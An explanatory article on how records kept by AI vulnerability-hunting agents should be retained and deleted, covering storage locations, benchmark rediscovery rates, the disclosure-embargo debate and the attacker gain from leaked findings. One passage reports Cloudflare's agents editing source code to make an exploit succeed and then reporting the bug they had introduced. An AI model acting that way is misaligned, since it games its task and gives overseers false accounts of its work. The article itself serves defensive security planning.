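# Memory, logging and retention policies for AI agents that find software vulnerabilities

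## How AI agents find vulnerabilities and where the findings are stored

A retention policy for an AI bug-finding agent sets out which records the agent and the systems around it keep, who may read them, and when to delete them. The agent is a large language model that uses tools to read source code, run programs and examine the results, then chooses what to try next. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, counted 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in open-source software in the year to 2 November 2026. To its knowledge, the software's maintainers had patched 629 of them by then. Descriptions of the rest are stored as text, usually in several places, and an attacker who obtains them can use them as readily as the maintainers can.

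### Why an unrepaired finding is dangerous

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another customer's files or running commands on a stranger's server. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, collects several official US definitions. All of them require that someone could exploit the weakness, which rules out most bugs. A finding is an agent's claim, confirmed or not, that a particular vulnerability exists, together with the evidence for it.

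The best evidence is a reproducer, also called a proof of concept, which is an input or a small program that triggers the vulnerability. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, which sets the reporting rules for the core of the Linux operating system, requires a reproducer with every security report, including a way to confirm that the flaw has occurred. A reproducer lets a maintainer (the person or group responsible for the software) test whether a repair works, but it also saves an attacker from having to find the vulnerability.

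A finding is dangerous from discovery until users install the patch, because anyone who reads it can attack unpatched copies of the software. The danger continues after the patch's release. Anthropic warns, alongside its own count of patched flaws, that a released patch may not have reached most of the machines that need it.

Security researchers manage this period through coordinated disclosure, telling the maintainer privately first and publishing the details after a repair or a deadline. CERT/CC describes the practice as a way to reduce the attacker's advantage while the repair is under way, and its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces it to two recurring questions: what to do with the knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when. The second question also applies to stored files, because a researcher can follow every rule of disclosure and still leave the full details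 in a log that many colleagues can open.

### One finding, from search to publication

Suppose an operator, the organisation that runs the agents, has them search a hypothetical image library for vulnerabilities. Some image files carry a palette, a list of the colours in the picture. The library sets aside room for 256 colours and then copies as many as the file declares. If a file declares 300, the library writes past the end of that space and overwrites whatever is next in memory. An attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully may be able to run code on the computer of anyone who opens the picture.

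The early stages below follow *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), in which Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, describes the system it runs over 128 of its own code repositories. First, several agents read the code and write a description of its structure and the ways an attacker could reach it. Each hunting agent then takes one class of attack. The agent assigned to memory errors reads the palette code, compiles a fragment of the library inside a sandbox (an environment closed off from other systems) and feeds the fragment malformed pictures until it crashes.

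Before anyone has reported the flaw, information about it already exists in five places. The working context, which is the text available to the model during the session, contains the faulty lines and the agent's reasoning about them. Scratch files on disk include the test program and the picture that caused the crash. The surrounding system keeps a tool log of the commands and their results. A transcript records the whole session. Anthropic warns that transcripts in Claude Code, its coding agent, include everything that passes through a tool, such as file contents, command output and pasted text. Finally, unless the operator runs the model on its own machines, every prompt and reply has passed through the model provider's servers.

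An agent's working context disappears unless it is saved. Cloudflare found that after about an hour the context filled up and the model lost bugs it had found earlier in the session, so the company saved results outside the context as they appeared. Other designs add persistent memory, meaning anything an agent writes in one session that a later session can read. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, gives a database of prior findings as an example. For the image library, the agent might write a one-line note that is enough to lead a reader to the flaw: "The palette copy lacks a length check; try the animation loader next."

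The hunting agent now files an unchecked finding, called a candidate. Before filing, Cloudflare's agents must state who the attacker would be and which boundary the flaw crosses. A finding that passes checking also includes a test that triggers the flaw in the unmodified code, and a proposed repair. All of this goes into a findings database. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a corresponding record with fields for the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it.

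Validation comes next, because agents report many invalid findings. Cloudflare found agents editing the source code to make an exploit work, then reporting the bug they had created. Ordinary code first checks that the files named in a finding exist. A second agent, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the claim. Findings that survive both checks go to a separate system built on a different model, which merges duplicates and searches the company's wiki, tickets and configuration files to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in live services.

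If the second model comes from another company, a second model provider also has a copy of the findings. Validation also makes the record more valuable to a thief, because it separates the flaws that an attacker could exploit today from the theoretical ones. Of 20,799 candidates at Cloudflare, about 12,057 survived validation. After Cloudflare added findings from another system and removed duplicates and low-risk items, 7,245 went to engineering teams. The discarded candidates deserve protection too, because some are plausible findings that no one has yet managed to reproduce and may be real vulnerabilities.

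People check findings more slowly than models produce them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that prompting a model to report a problem is easy, but checking a report that looks right but is wrong is slow. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce findings and write reports. By November 2026 they had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2 per cent as real, a figure that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had sent a further 3,225 findings to maintainers without that independent check. More than 28,000 other candidates had been neither reviewed by the firms nor sent directly to maintainers. Some must be duplicates or mistakes, but the backlog is still a large store of unrepaired flaws. Outside review also creates copies of findings at the reviewing firms.

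A reviewer confirms the crash in the image library and sends the maintainer a private report. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, for example, such a report contains the impact, the affected versions, the steps to reproduce the flaw and, where feasible, a packaged environment for reproducing it. The maintainer's mailbox and bug tracker now have copies that the operator cannot delete.

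The maintainer writes a repair or adapts one that an agent proposed. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* advises that fixes are generally better when written in the session that found the bug, because the model's reasoning is still in its context. An operator that discards the session immediately loses this advantage. The repair also leaves traces of the bug. The test that proves the repair works is also a reproducer, and in open-source software anyone can compare the code before and after the change. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings by November 2026 and knows of 629 patches, so about 4,450 reports have no repair that it knows of.

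Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a usual wait of 30 days between a patch and the publication of full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. Until then, the company's public ledger shows only a hash commitment (a fingerprint that will later prove the hidden document existed unchanged) and, once the maintainer has the report, the flaw's status, discovery date and severity.

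### The copies and their default lifetimes

How long most of these copies last depends on default settings, which differ by product and account type. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts to the company's most capable models, and the models' replies, to be kept for at least 30 days, with limited exceptions. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and keeps certain stored objects, such as uploaded files, until the customer deletes them.

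The type of account affects whether coding sessions are used for training and how long they are kept. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company does not train its generative models on business customers' coding sessions unless they opt in. If a consumer account permits training, the company keeps its data for five years. A researcher who hunts for bugs from a personal subscription may therefore be under quite different terms from their employer's. Where transcripts are stored also varies. GitHub copies sessions from its Copilot command-line agent to the user's online account by default, but for business accounts an administrator must first allow it.

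| The copy and what it contains | Who can read it | How long it lasts by default | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context: code, reasoning and tool results in current use | The agent; the model provider's servers | Until the session ends or the context overflows; an encrypted cache at OpenAI can last 24 hours | The operator, by ending the session; the cache expires by itself |
| Scratch files and crash inputs: test programs, the malformed picture | Anyone with access to the machine or sandbox | As long as the transcript in Claude Code's scratch directory; elsewhere, until someone clears the disk | The operator |
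| Persistent memory: notes for later sessions | Later sessions; anyone who can open the files | No expiry in Claude Code | The operator |
| Tool logs: commands and their results | The operator's engineers and security staff | No common default; the operator chooses | Whoever administers the logging system |
| Transcript: messages, available reasoning, tool calls, results | Anyone who can open the files; in Claude Code they are unencrypted | 30 days in Claude Code; no limit for sessions last continued in the Claude desktop app | The operator |
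| Model provider's copy: prompts and replies | The provider's automated safety systems; its staff in some cases | At least 30 days for Anthropic's most capable models; up to 30 days for abuse logs at OpenAI | The provider; the operator only for some stored objects |
| Findings database: location, explanation, reproducer, proposed repair | Security staff; agents at later stages | No expiry unless the operator sets one | The operator |
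| Reports: the same details, written for people | Reviewing firms and maintainers | Each recipient decides | Each recipient |
| Backups and snapshots: duplicates of any of the above | Whoever administers the backups | Until the backup system overwrites them; no expiry for Claude Code's heap snapshots | The operator, in a separate step |
| Training data: sessions that the customer has released for training | The model provider | Five years for consumer accounts that permit it | The provider; deletion does not undo completed training |

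The default settings keep the more dangerous records longer. Claude Code deletes transcripts, which are long and repetitive, after a month. A memory note or database entry is short, easy to search and free of false starts, and it stays until someone removes it. Claude Code also has a command that clears a project's transcripts and memory, but Anthropic lists what it leaves behind, including the scratch directory, a folder of backups and any heap snapshot (a dump of the program's memory that contains the full conversation). An operator that runs the command to erase its records of the palette flaw may still have the crashing picture on disk.

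### A stored record and the ability to find the flaw again

Even if the operator deletes every copy, the model that found the palette flaw can still find it, and perhaps other models can too. Arguments about retention often confuse the stored record of a flaw with a model's ability to find it. The record is a piece of text or a file, such as the database entry or the malformed picture, and anyone who opens it learns within minutes where the flaw is, without needing any skill in searching. The ability existed before the first search and comes from the model's trained weights, together with the tools, prompts and computing time that someone supplies.

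An agent that is able to find a vulnerability may still miss it on a given run. In Cloudflare's early, single-session version, one run found about half of the bugs that repeated runs found, and mostly the simpler ones. Different models found different shares of the bugs in the same code. A full scan of a complex repository took hours, just over 14 in the worst case, and produced candidates that still needed checking. Someone who steals the finished record skips all of that work, including judging which flaws an attacker can reach.

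Training can turn an agent's records into abilities, which blurs the line between the two. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* tells consumers that models "do not store text like a database" and do not consult their training data afterwards. It also says that Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat personal data captured incidentally in training, a precaution that would be pointless if a model could never reproduce its training data. If an agent's sessions are never used for training, the line stays clear, and an operator's promise that the agent forgets each flaw covers only its records.

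Deleting those records early limits what an intruder or a careless employee can expose, but keeping them longer lets someone check afterwards whether the agent stayed within its permitted targets and who knew of a flaw on what date. Such checks are already hard. Nie and colleagues concluded that researchers have built security agents that can act, but not yet agents whose behaviour anyone can audit. The Linux kernel documentation tells reporters to treat any bug found with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to find it at once, but it also tells them not to post the reproducer, the file that triggers the flaw. If the kernel developers are right, an operator gains much less from deleting a bug's description early than from deleting its reproducer early.

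## How often another model finds the same vulnerability

Rediscovery means that a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. The kernel developers' rule and the argument that deleting a finding is pointless are both based on the assumption that rediscovery happens quickly whenever AI found the vulnerability. This assumption fits web applications fairly well but large programs written in C much less well.

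Two 2017 studies estimated how often a vulnerability found by one party is also found by another. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examined about 200 exploits from a private collection. It estimated that outsiders find about 5.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, counted repeat reports in the records of projects such as Chrome and Firefox and estimated 15 to 20 per cent. The rates probably differ partly because people privately keep exploits that were hard to come by, whereas bug trackers contain many flaws that several people could have found. Humans did the searching in both studies, so neither figure is a reliable guide to rediscovery in 2026, now that AI agents also search for vulnerabilities.

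### Tests that give the model the right files

In laboratory tests, researchers usually measure recall, the share of a known set of vulnerabilities that a model finds under fixed conditions. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026) measured recall on 95 vulnerabilities that an AI system had already found in eight projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the file-transfer tool curl. Each has a CVE number, the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability. The researchers used the code from before the vulnerabilities were fixed.

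Ten inexpensive models searched that code. Each ran four times on every case with a short security briefing it had written for itself, and four times without one. Further model calls filtered out weak findings. A larger model then judged the rest without knowing which model had produced them. It accepted a match only if the finding had the right code path, cause, impact and starting point for an attacker.

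The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities in four runs. All ten models together found 84 with the briefing, and the runs without it found one of the remaining 11.

Whether a model found a vulnerability depended a good deal on luck. In 62 per cent of the cases where a model found one, it missed the same vulnerability in at least one of its four runs. Mixing models worked better than repeating one. Twelve runs shared among three cheap models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while four runs of GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128. An attacker who already knows where to look therefore doesn't need a leading model or much money.

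The programming language made more difference than the type of flaw. The median model found 81 per cent of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript code, 63 per cent in PHP and 31 per cent in C. Nine of the eleven vulnerabilities that every model missed were in C. The pattern held even among flaws of the same type, with about eight of the ten models finding a typical access-control flaw in JavaScript and about three finding one in C. Simecek and colleagues guess that this is because the point where untrusted input enters a web application is usually visible in the file itself, whereas a flaw in C often depends on values that many separate functions have built up.

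Two features of the test raise its numbers. For each vulnerability, the scanner received a list of one to seven files that always included the faulty one, and the files on a typical list totalled only 911 lines. Someone who starts with a whole repository has to find those lines first, which HoF-Bench does not measure.

The other feature is the choice of vulnerabilities. All 95 came from the public list of AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability scanners and employed or was affiliated with every author. The reference scanner also follows an AISLE design. Flaws that AISLE's system could not find could not enter the test, so the set leans towards flaws that this kind of scanner can find. The paper discloses all this, and the researchers have published their data for others to audit. Some models may also have been trained on the published CVEs. On the other hand, the researchers left the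 most capable models out of the search, and those might well have done better.

AISLE had made a similar case in April 2026 with a much smaller test. Open-weight models that use only 3 to 5 billion parameters at a time reproduced much of the published analysis of several vulnerabilities that leading models had found. But AISLE had first isolated the relevant code for them, which removed most of the search. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) calls AISLE's essay a useful sanity check and reports a more controlled test with fixed prompts, repeated attempts and saved transcripts.

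A test at University College London used six vulnerabilities linked to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose bug-finding Anthropic publicised in April 2026. The vulnerabilities were in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux and in the video software FFmpeg. Three models each tried three times to find each vulnerability, and were given the faulty file every time. Only 6 of the 54 attempts found the intended vulnerability.

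GPT-5.5 made five of the six matches. It found the FreeBSD flaw every time. That flaw closely resembles the palette bug in the hypothetical image library. The code copies data into a 128-byte space without checking its length, which the attacker chooses, and the copy and the unchecked length are close together in the file. No model found the OpenBSD flaw, in which a malformed message corrupts a list of missing data and the damage appears only when another part of the code relies on that list. The models kept proposing other suspicious places in the same file. David and Gervais found that attempts failed mainly in this way, with the model committing early to a plausible alternative.

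The paper attributes the remaining match, one success in 18 attempts, to "Claude Opus 4.7", but its methods section gives the model's identifier as claude-opus-4-20250514, which belongs to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The identifier for Kimi K2, which found nothing, also belongs to a preview version from the summer of 2025. Unless the identifiers are wrong, two thirds of the attempts came from models that were most of a year old when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the overall score of 6 in 54 is weak evidence of what a rival with an up-to-date model could do. GPT-5.5's 5 in 18 is the more useful figure, although OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

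The two tests mostly agree when their results are counted the same way. HoF-Bench counts a vulnerability as found if any of four runs finds it, while David and Gervais count every attempt separately. By HoF-Bench's method, GPT-5.5 found two of its six assigned vulnerabilities in their test (33 per cent), or three (50 per cent) if we include one it found while looking for a different one in the same file. All six are in C code, where the median model in HoF-Bench found 31 per cent and the best found 62 per cent. Six vulnerabilities are far too few for a precise rate, but both results suggest that a capable model given the right file finds a C vulnerability about half the time or less.

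### A search without hints

In practice, searchers rarely know which file contains a vulnerability. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepBinary, a benchmark covering twelve components of the Windows kernel, in which models got no hint of where to look. The agents worked from compiled program files, without source code or internet access. They could read any function, write test programs and crash the machine as often as they liked.

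Each of seven models generated up to 3 million output tokens per component, a far longer search than in the London test, where GPT-5.5 used about 26,000 per attempt. Every finding needed a reproducer, which an automated judge replayed on fresh machines. The judge merged findings that a single minimal repair would fix. The researchers then ran the reproducers on a version of Windows nine months newer to see which vulnerabilities were still present.

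| Model | Distinct bugs found | Still open nine months later | Cost per distinct bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 46 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 23 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 11 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 13 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 11 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 5 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 1 | $23 |

These counts show the overlap, meaning the share of discovered vulnerabilities that more than one searcher found. The second-to-last column adds up to 110 findings of 70 separate defects. Only 16 of the 70 (23 per cent) were found by more than one model. The other 54 were each found by a single model, though all seven had examined the same programs with the same budget.

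Models often missed a vulnerability even after opening the function that contained it. For 77 of the 110 findings, another model had inspected the faulty function by the same point in its own search but never reported a bug there. In one case, only GLM 5.3, one of the weakest performers overall, reported the bug, after about 600,000 tokens. The other six models had all read the function within their first 58,000 tokens.

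Even the same model does not reliably find the same defects on every run. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol many more times with different analysis tools, which brought the total of open, previously unknown defects to 146. Of the 76 that only these extra runs found, 58 appeared in just one run each.

From January to September 2026, Microsoft repaired 228 vulnerabilities in the version under test. The seven models together had found 58 of them, about a quarter. An attacker who spent $26,000 to run all seven searches would have missed the other 170.

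The overlap looks much larger as a share of the models' findings. The models reported 64 findings of the most serious kinds, which could let an attacker run code remotely or gain control of the machine. By September, Microsoft's updates had fixed the exact defect in 48 of them. Someone else, perhaps Microsoft's staff or an outside researcher, must have found most of those 48 by then. If an operator had discovered one of them in December 2025 and kept it secret, someone else would probably have found it within nine months.

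The updates had fixed only 10 of the 70 findings that merely crash the machine. Microsoft may fix serious flaws first, so this low rate does not show that fewer people knew of them. Some of the matches may also reflect training, since up to 27 of all 248 findings could have come from a fix that was already public when the model was trained. Even without those, the serious findings are the best evidence in DeepBinary that other people find the same vulnerabilities.

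Longer searches would probably raise the overlap. GPT-6 Sol found 43 of its 116 bugs in the last third of its budget, with no sign that it was running out of bugs to find. Kim and colleagues could run only one search per model and component in the main comparison, so chance may be why no second model found some of the 54 single-finder defects.

### What maintainers report

Open-source maintainers see rediscovery as duplicate reports, which several say have become routine. The Linux kernel documentation treats bugs found with AI as public because the security team has found that different researchers often report the same bug on the same day. The kernel developer Willy Tarreau proposed this rule in May 2026. The rules already allowed public reports of bugs that anyone could find with a widely available automated scanner, and Tarreau's patch put AI tools in the same category. Maintainers who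 need the reproducer can ask the reporter for it privately.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, said when announcing a test release that different people were finding the same bugs with the same AI tools, according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026). He said members of the private security list spent their time forwarding reports, or telling the people who sent them that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier. Torvalds called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" and said handling them privately wasted everybody's time.

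Other projects describe the same thing. Much of their evidence comes from *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April and May 2026 discussion on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issue within the embargo period, when everyone involved has agreed to keep a flaw secret. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) added that duplicate kernel reports arrive within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle wrote that others had come to similar conclusions, including the makers of three DNS servers, the programs that translate website names into addresses.

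The file-transfer tool curl has had a similar experience. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports arrive at about twice the 2025 rate and that almost all involve AI. The project now easily gets very detailed duplicates. Only 15 or 16 per cent of its reports are confirmed as vulnerabilities, so many of them have no bearing on how often people rediscover real ones.

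### The dispute over embargoes

Jeremy Stanley (2026), who helps handle vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, had opened the discussion by asking whether embargoes on AI-found bugs still served any purpose. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) answered that maintainers should treat such bugs as already public, because any model will probably give a similar answer to the next person who asks a similar question. If that person is honest, the project receives a duplicate report; otherwise, attacks begin while the maintainers are still keeping the bug secret.

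Tarreau went further, arguing in a message to the list (2026) that embargoes work against security because users stay exposed for as long as the maintainers wait. A determined attacker can run a small model several times instead of a large one. Tarreau releases fixes at once and leaves unnecessary details out of their public descriptions.

Stanley also had practical reasons for working in public. Handling so many reports privately was causing accidents that broke embargoes early, and working in public would let many more people help with fixes.

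Stanley shared counter-arguments from colleagues. One was that AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that somebody else can find a bug with the same service is much like saying that anybody can find any bug with enough time and money.

The costs in the laboratory tests weaken this objection but don't remove it. In DeepBinary, finding some new bug cost between $11 and $386. Finding a particular bug costs more, as the 170 Microsoft fixes that no model anticipated show. An attacker who will accept any way in pays only the lower cost of finding some bug. The higher cost of finding a particular bug protects an operator's specific finding, but nobody can estimate that cost in advance.

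ROI AI (2026), a vendor that posted from a sales address, disputed the maintainers' accounts of duplicates. It wrote that it had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack and that nobody had called any of them a duplicate. It also argued that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers, and it claimed to be using language models to gather sensitive details from careless bug reports and code comments. Bachmeyer replied that the lack of a response proves little when many maintainers have stopped answering bad reports, and suspected that the poster was a machine promoting a product. A dozen reports from one vendor cannot outweigh the maintainers' accounts, but the risk of someone harvesting details from public text is a real drawback of the kernel's approach.

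Rediscovery gives maintainers a reason to release repairs quickly, but Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, pointed out that language models also make it easier to turn a repair into an attack. Projects that share a flaw therefore have more reason to release their repairs at the same time, which they cannot arrange without some secrecy beforehand. Stanley took a middle position, advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they are necessary.

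### Why duplicates exaggerate the rediscovery of hard bugs

A count of duplicate reports gives the most weight to the vulnerabilities that are easiest to find. Suppose people find 100 vulnerabilities in a program this year. Ten people each find the same 20 easy ones, and the other 80 have one finder each. The maintainers receive 280 reports, of which 180, or 64 per cent, are duplicates, yet only 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities have more than one finder. Someone who saw only the duplicate rate would conclude that keeping a vulnerability secret is pointless, which would be wrong for 80 of the 100. The count also omits vulnerabilities that nobody found.

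Some duplicate reports describe vulnerabilities that were no longer secret, as when Torvalds's colleagues answer that a bug was already fixed last month. Other duplicates come from a single finder. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings.

Bagnall's estimate for Samba avoids part of the problem because it counts vulnerabilities, not reports. He wrote that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs had more than one report. The invalid ones were "all invalid in their own ways", so a second report is at least a hint that a bug is real. One third is not far from the 23 per cent overlap in DeepBinary, but this may be a coincidence, since the two figures come from very different settings and Bagnall's is an impression.

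Duplicate reports can also understate how many others have found a vulnerability, because they count only the finders who report it, and an attacker would stay silent. If an easy vulnerability already has five reports, it would be reckless to assume that everyone who found it is honest. When a hard one has a single report, there is almost no information about who else has found it.

### From test results to the odds for one finding

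An operator deciding how to store a finding wants to know the chance that somebody else will find the same vulnerability within, say, a year. None of these tests measured that directly. If n independent searches are made in the year, and each has probability p of finding the vulnerability, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 50 searches, that chance is 64 per cent if p is 1 in 50, and 1 per cent if p is 1 in 5,000. Recall in a test such as HoF-Bench helps to estimate p, but only for a searcher who already has the right files, and it doesn't help to estimate n.

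Many people search popular software for flaws, so n for the Linux kernel or Windows must be large. A company's internal payroll system may have an n close to zero, since outsiders cannot read its code. The same model would produce very different yearly rates in the two places. Overlap also depends on effort. For the same Windows components and the same nine months, Kim and colleagues' models found a quarter of the flaws Microsoft repaired, while Microsoft repaired three quarters of the serious flaws the models found.

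An average value of p is also misleading, because some vulnerabilities are much harder to find than others. The averages in HoF-Bench imply that a single run found a little over a third of the 95 vulnerabilities. If all 95 had been equally hard, forty such runs would almost certainly have found every one, but the forty runs with a briefing missed 11. Extra searches soon find the easy vulnerabilities and then find the rest slowly, partly because models miss some of the same ones, so the searches are not fully independent.

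An operator can test its own findings instead of relying on an average. It can run several cheap models on the affected files, without telling them about the finding, and check whether any of them reports it. At HoF-Bench prices, twelve runs across three models cost about 70 cents per vulnerability. The operator should run open-weight models on its own machines where possible, to avoid leaving another copy of the finding with a model provider. If a cheap model reports the vulnerability, the operator should expect others to find it soon, at least where outsiders can read the code. If none of them does, the vulnerability is probably harder to find than most. A stronger model may still find it, as AISLE's system had found the 11 vulnerabilities that every model in HoF-Bench missed.

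## What deleting a record still protects

If a thief's own model can find a flaw, a stolen record of that flaw seems to give the thief nothing new. Deleting the record would then deprive the operator of useful evidence without protecting anyone. This argument becomes stronger as capable models spread. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and predicted that such abilities would soon reach people with no commitment to using them safely.

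Attackers can also do a lot of damage without secret flaws. *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) describes a criminal whose AI agent attacked 19,979 servers running Metabase, a data-analysis program, and took full control of 1,093 of them. The agent used no previously unknown flaw, and the model cost about $27, according to the criminal's own accounts.

As far as anyone can tell, most known flaws are never used in an attack. The security firm VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. By this reasoning, a thief who stole a long list of findings would have little use for most of it.

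The low rate of attacks may be partly due to secrecy, so it doesn't show that deleting records is unnecessary. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic's project had reported more than 23,000 findings, of which only 126 had become published CVEs. Attackers could use the rest only by finding them independently or stealing them. Anthropic has reported roughly 4,450 findings for which it knows of no repair. A thief who used only 1.3 per cent of them would still have 59 working attacks, and could choose the best ones. The Metabase attack failed on about 95 per cent of its targets. A record of an unrepaired flaw is most useful against the well-maintained systems that such low-effort attacks cannot enter.

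### How many days a leak gives an attacker

How much a leak helps an attacker depends on how soon that attacker would have found the flaw anyway. Suppose a thief copies a record today and users will have the repair in t days. Without the record, the thief would have had to search for the flaw and would have found it after some unknown number of days, T. If T is less than t, the leak gives the thief T extra days of knowing about the flaw before the repair. Otherwise, the thief would have found the flaw too late to use it, so the leak gives them all t days.

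If the thief would find the flaw at a constant rate r per day, the chance that the search is still unsuccessful after s days is e^(−rs). Adding up that chance over every day until the repair gives the average number of extra days of knowledge:

extra days = (1 − e^(−rt)) / r

The half-life is the time after which the thief has an even chance of having found the flaw, and the rate r equals 0.693 divided by the half-life. The half-lives in this table are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works, not measurements.

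| Assumed half-life | Extra days if the repair is 7 days away | 60 days away | 335 days away | Total for 1,000 records, each 60 days from repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1,400 |
| 14 days | 5.9 | 19 | 20 | 19,000 |
| 1 year | 7.0 | 57 | 248 | 57,000 |

If a repair is 60 days away and the half-life for rediscovery is one year, a thief who steals the record gains nearly the whole 60 days. Even a half-life of 14 days, which is fast, gives the thief 19 extra days. Deletion would be pointless only if the half-life were about a day or the repair arrived almost at once.

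Evidence from Windows suggests a half-life between the table's two longer ones. Microsoft fixed three quarters of the models' most serious findings within nine months, which implies a half-life of about four and a half months if the rate was constant. With that half-life, a leak 60 days before the repair would add 52 days. Discovery comes before repair, so the true half-life was probably shorter.

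That figure measures how soon anybody finds a flaw, but the formula should use the thief's own rate. Suppose 50 equally capable groups are searching, with a half-life of 14 days together and 700 days each. A leak to one of them then adds 58 of the 60 days. If some of the other groups are also hostile, they may already be attacking users when the thief arrives, so the theft does less additional harm. An operator should therefore consider the combined rate of everyone who would misuse the flaw, though nobody knows what share of searchers they make up. Honest searchers' reports, by contrast, can bring the repair forward and so reduce t.

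Uncertainty about the rate is a reason for more caution. If the half-life is equally likely to be 14 days or one year, the average gain is 38 days. This is higher than the 31 days the formula gives for the average of the two rates, because the one-year case adds so much to the average gain.

The total is proportional to the number of records, even if the same searchers would have found several of the flaws. For Anthropic's 4,450 reported findings without a known repair, if every repair is 60 days away, the formula gives about 85,000 extra days of knowledge with a half-life of 14 days and 252,000 with a half-life of one year. Most of the total comes from the flaws that are hardest to find. In a store of 20 easy flaws with a half-life of 14 days and 80 hard ones with a half-life of one year, the hard ones account for 92 per cent of the total.

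Harm may not grow as fast as these totals. An attacker who already has one way into a product gains less from a second, and has limited time to turn flaws into working attacks. But a longer list covers more products, and agents can help prepare attacks.

### What the thief learns from a record

A typical record contains many details about a flaw, and the location alone saves most of the search. Cheap models that had the right files in HoF-Bench cost about 70 cents per vulnerability. The Windows searches, which had no hints, cost about $450 for each vulnerability they found that Microsoft later repaired. The ratio between the two prices is only a rough guide, because the Windows searches also found other bugs for that money and compiled Windows code is harder to search than the web applications in HoF-Bench. The Windows searches give no price for most of the flaws that Microsoft repaired,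 because no model found them.

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens. At that price, the 26,000 tokens that GPT-5.5 used in a typical attempt on a known faulty file would cost about $3. The full 3 million tokens allowed for one Windows component would cost $375.

Confirmation that a flaw exists is valuable too, because a searcher can look at flawed code and miss the flaw, as models in the Windows test often did. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. A person who knows that a function contains a flaw will keep looking at it. Confirmation also saves the thief from chasing false leads, which made up 42 per cent of the candidates that Cloudflare's agents produced.

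Even a vague note can therefore carry much of the risk of the complete record. Suppose that a memory file names the faulty function in the image library but doesn't explain the palette bug, and that this cuts the thief's half-life for finding the flaw from one year to 14 days. If the repair is 60 days away, the thief would know about the flaw for about 38 days longer on average than without the note, which is two thirds of the extra time the complete record would give. For a flaw that is hard to find, deleting the reproducer but keeping a note of the location would leave most of the risk.

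The reproducer also gives the thief a starting point for an attack, although turning a crash into control of a machine may still take skill. The thief can use a severity ranking to decide which flaws are worth that effort.

A database also lets a thief search by topic. According to *the right fix*, a blog post by a Mozilla engineer, the person who broke into Mozilla's bug tracker searched it for "confused deputy" bugs, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its own privileges. Mozilla was then completing a redesign of Firefox that would eliminate this kind of bug, and had already released large parts of it. The redesign made some of the stolen information useless, which deleting the records after the theft could not have done.

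Finally, the database shows which flaws can still be exploited. A thief who finds a flaw independently cannot know whether the maintainer has already received a report and is about to release a fix. The operator's records often contain that information, along with any deadline for publishing the flaw.

### Thefts of vulnerability records

Companies rarely admit to losing such records. When Reuters investigated in 2017, Mozilla was the only software maker it knew to have disclosed a breach of a large vulnerability database. Of the victims of the four break-ins below, only Mozilla has confirmed that an attacker used the stolen information.

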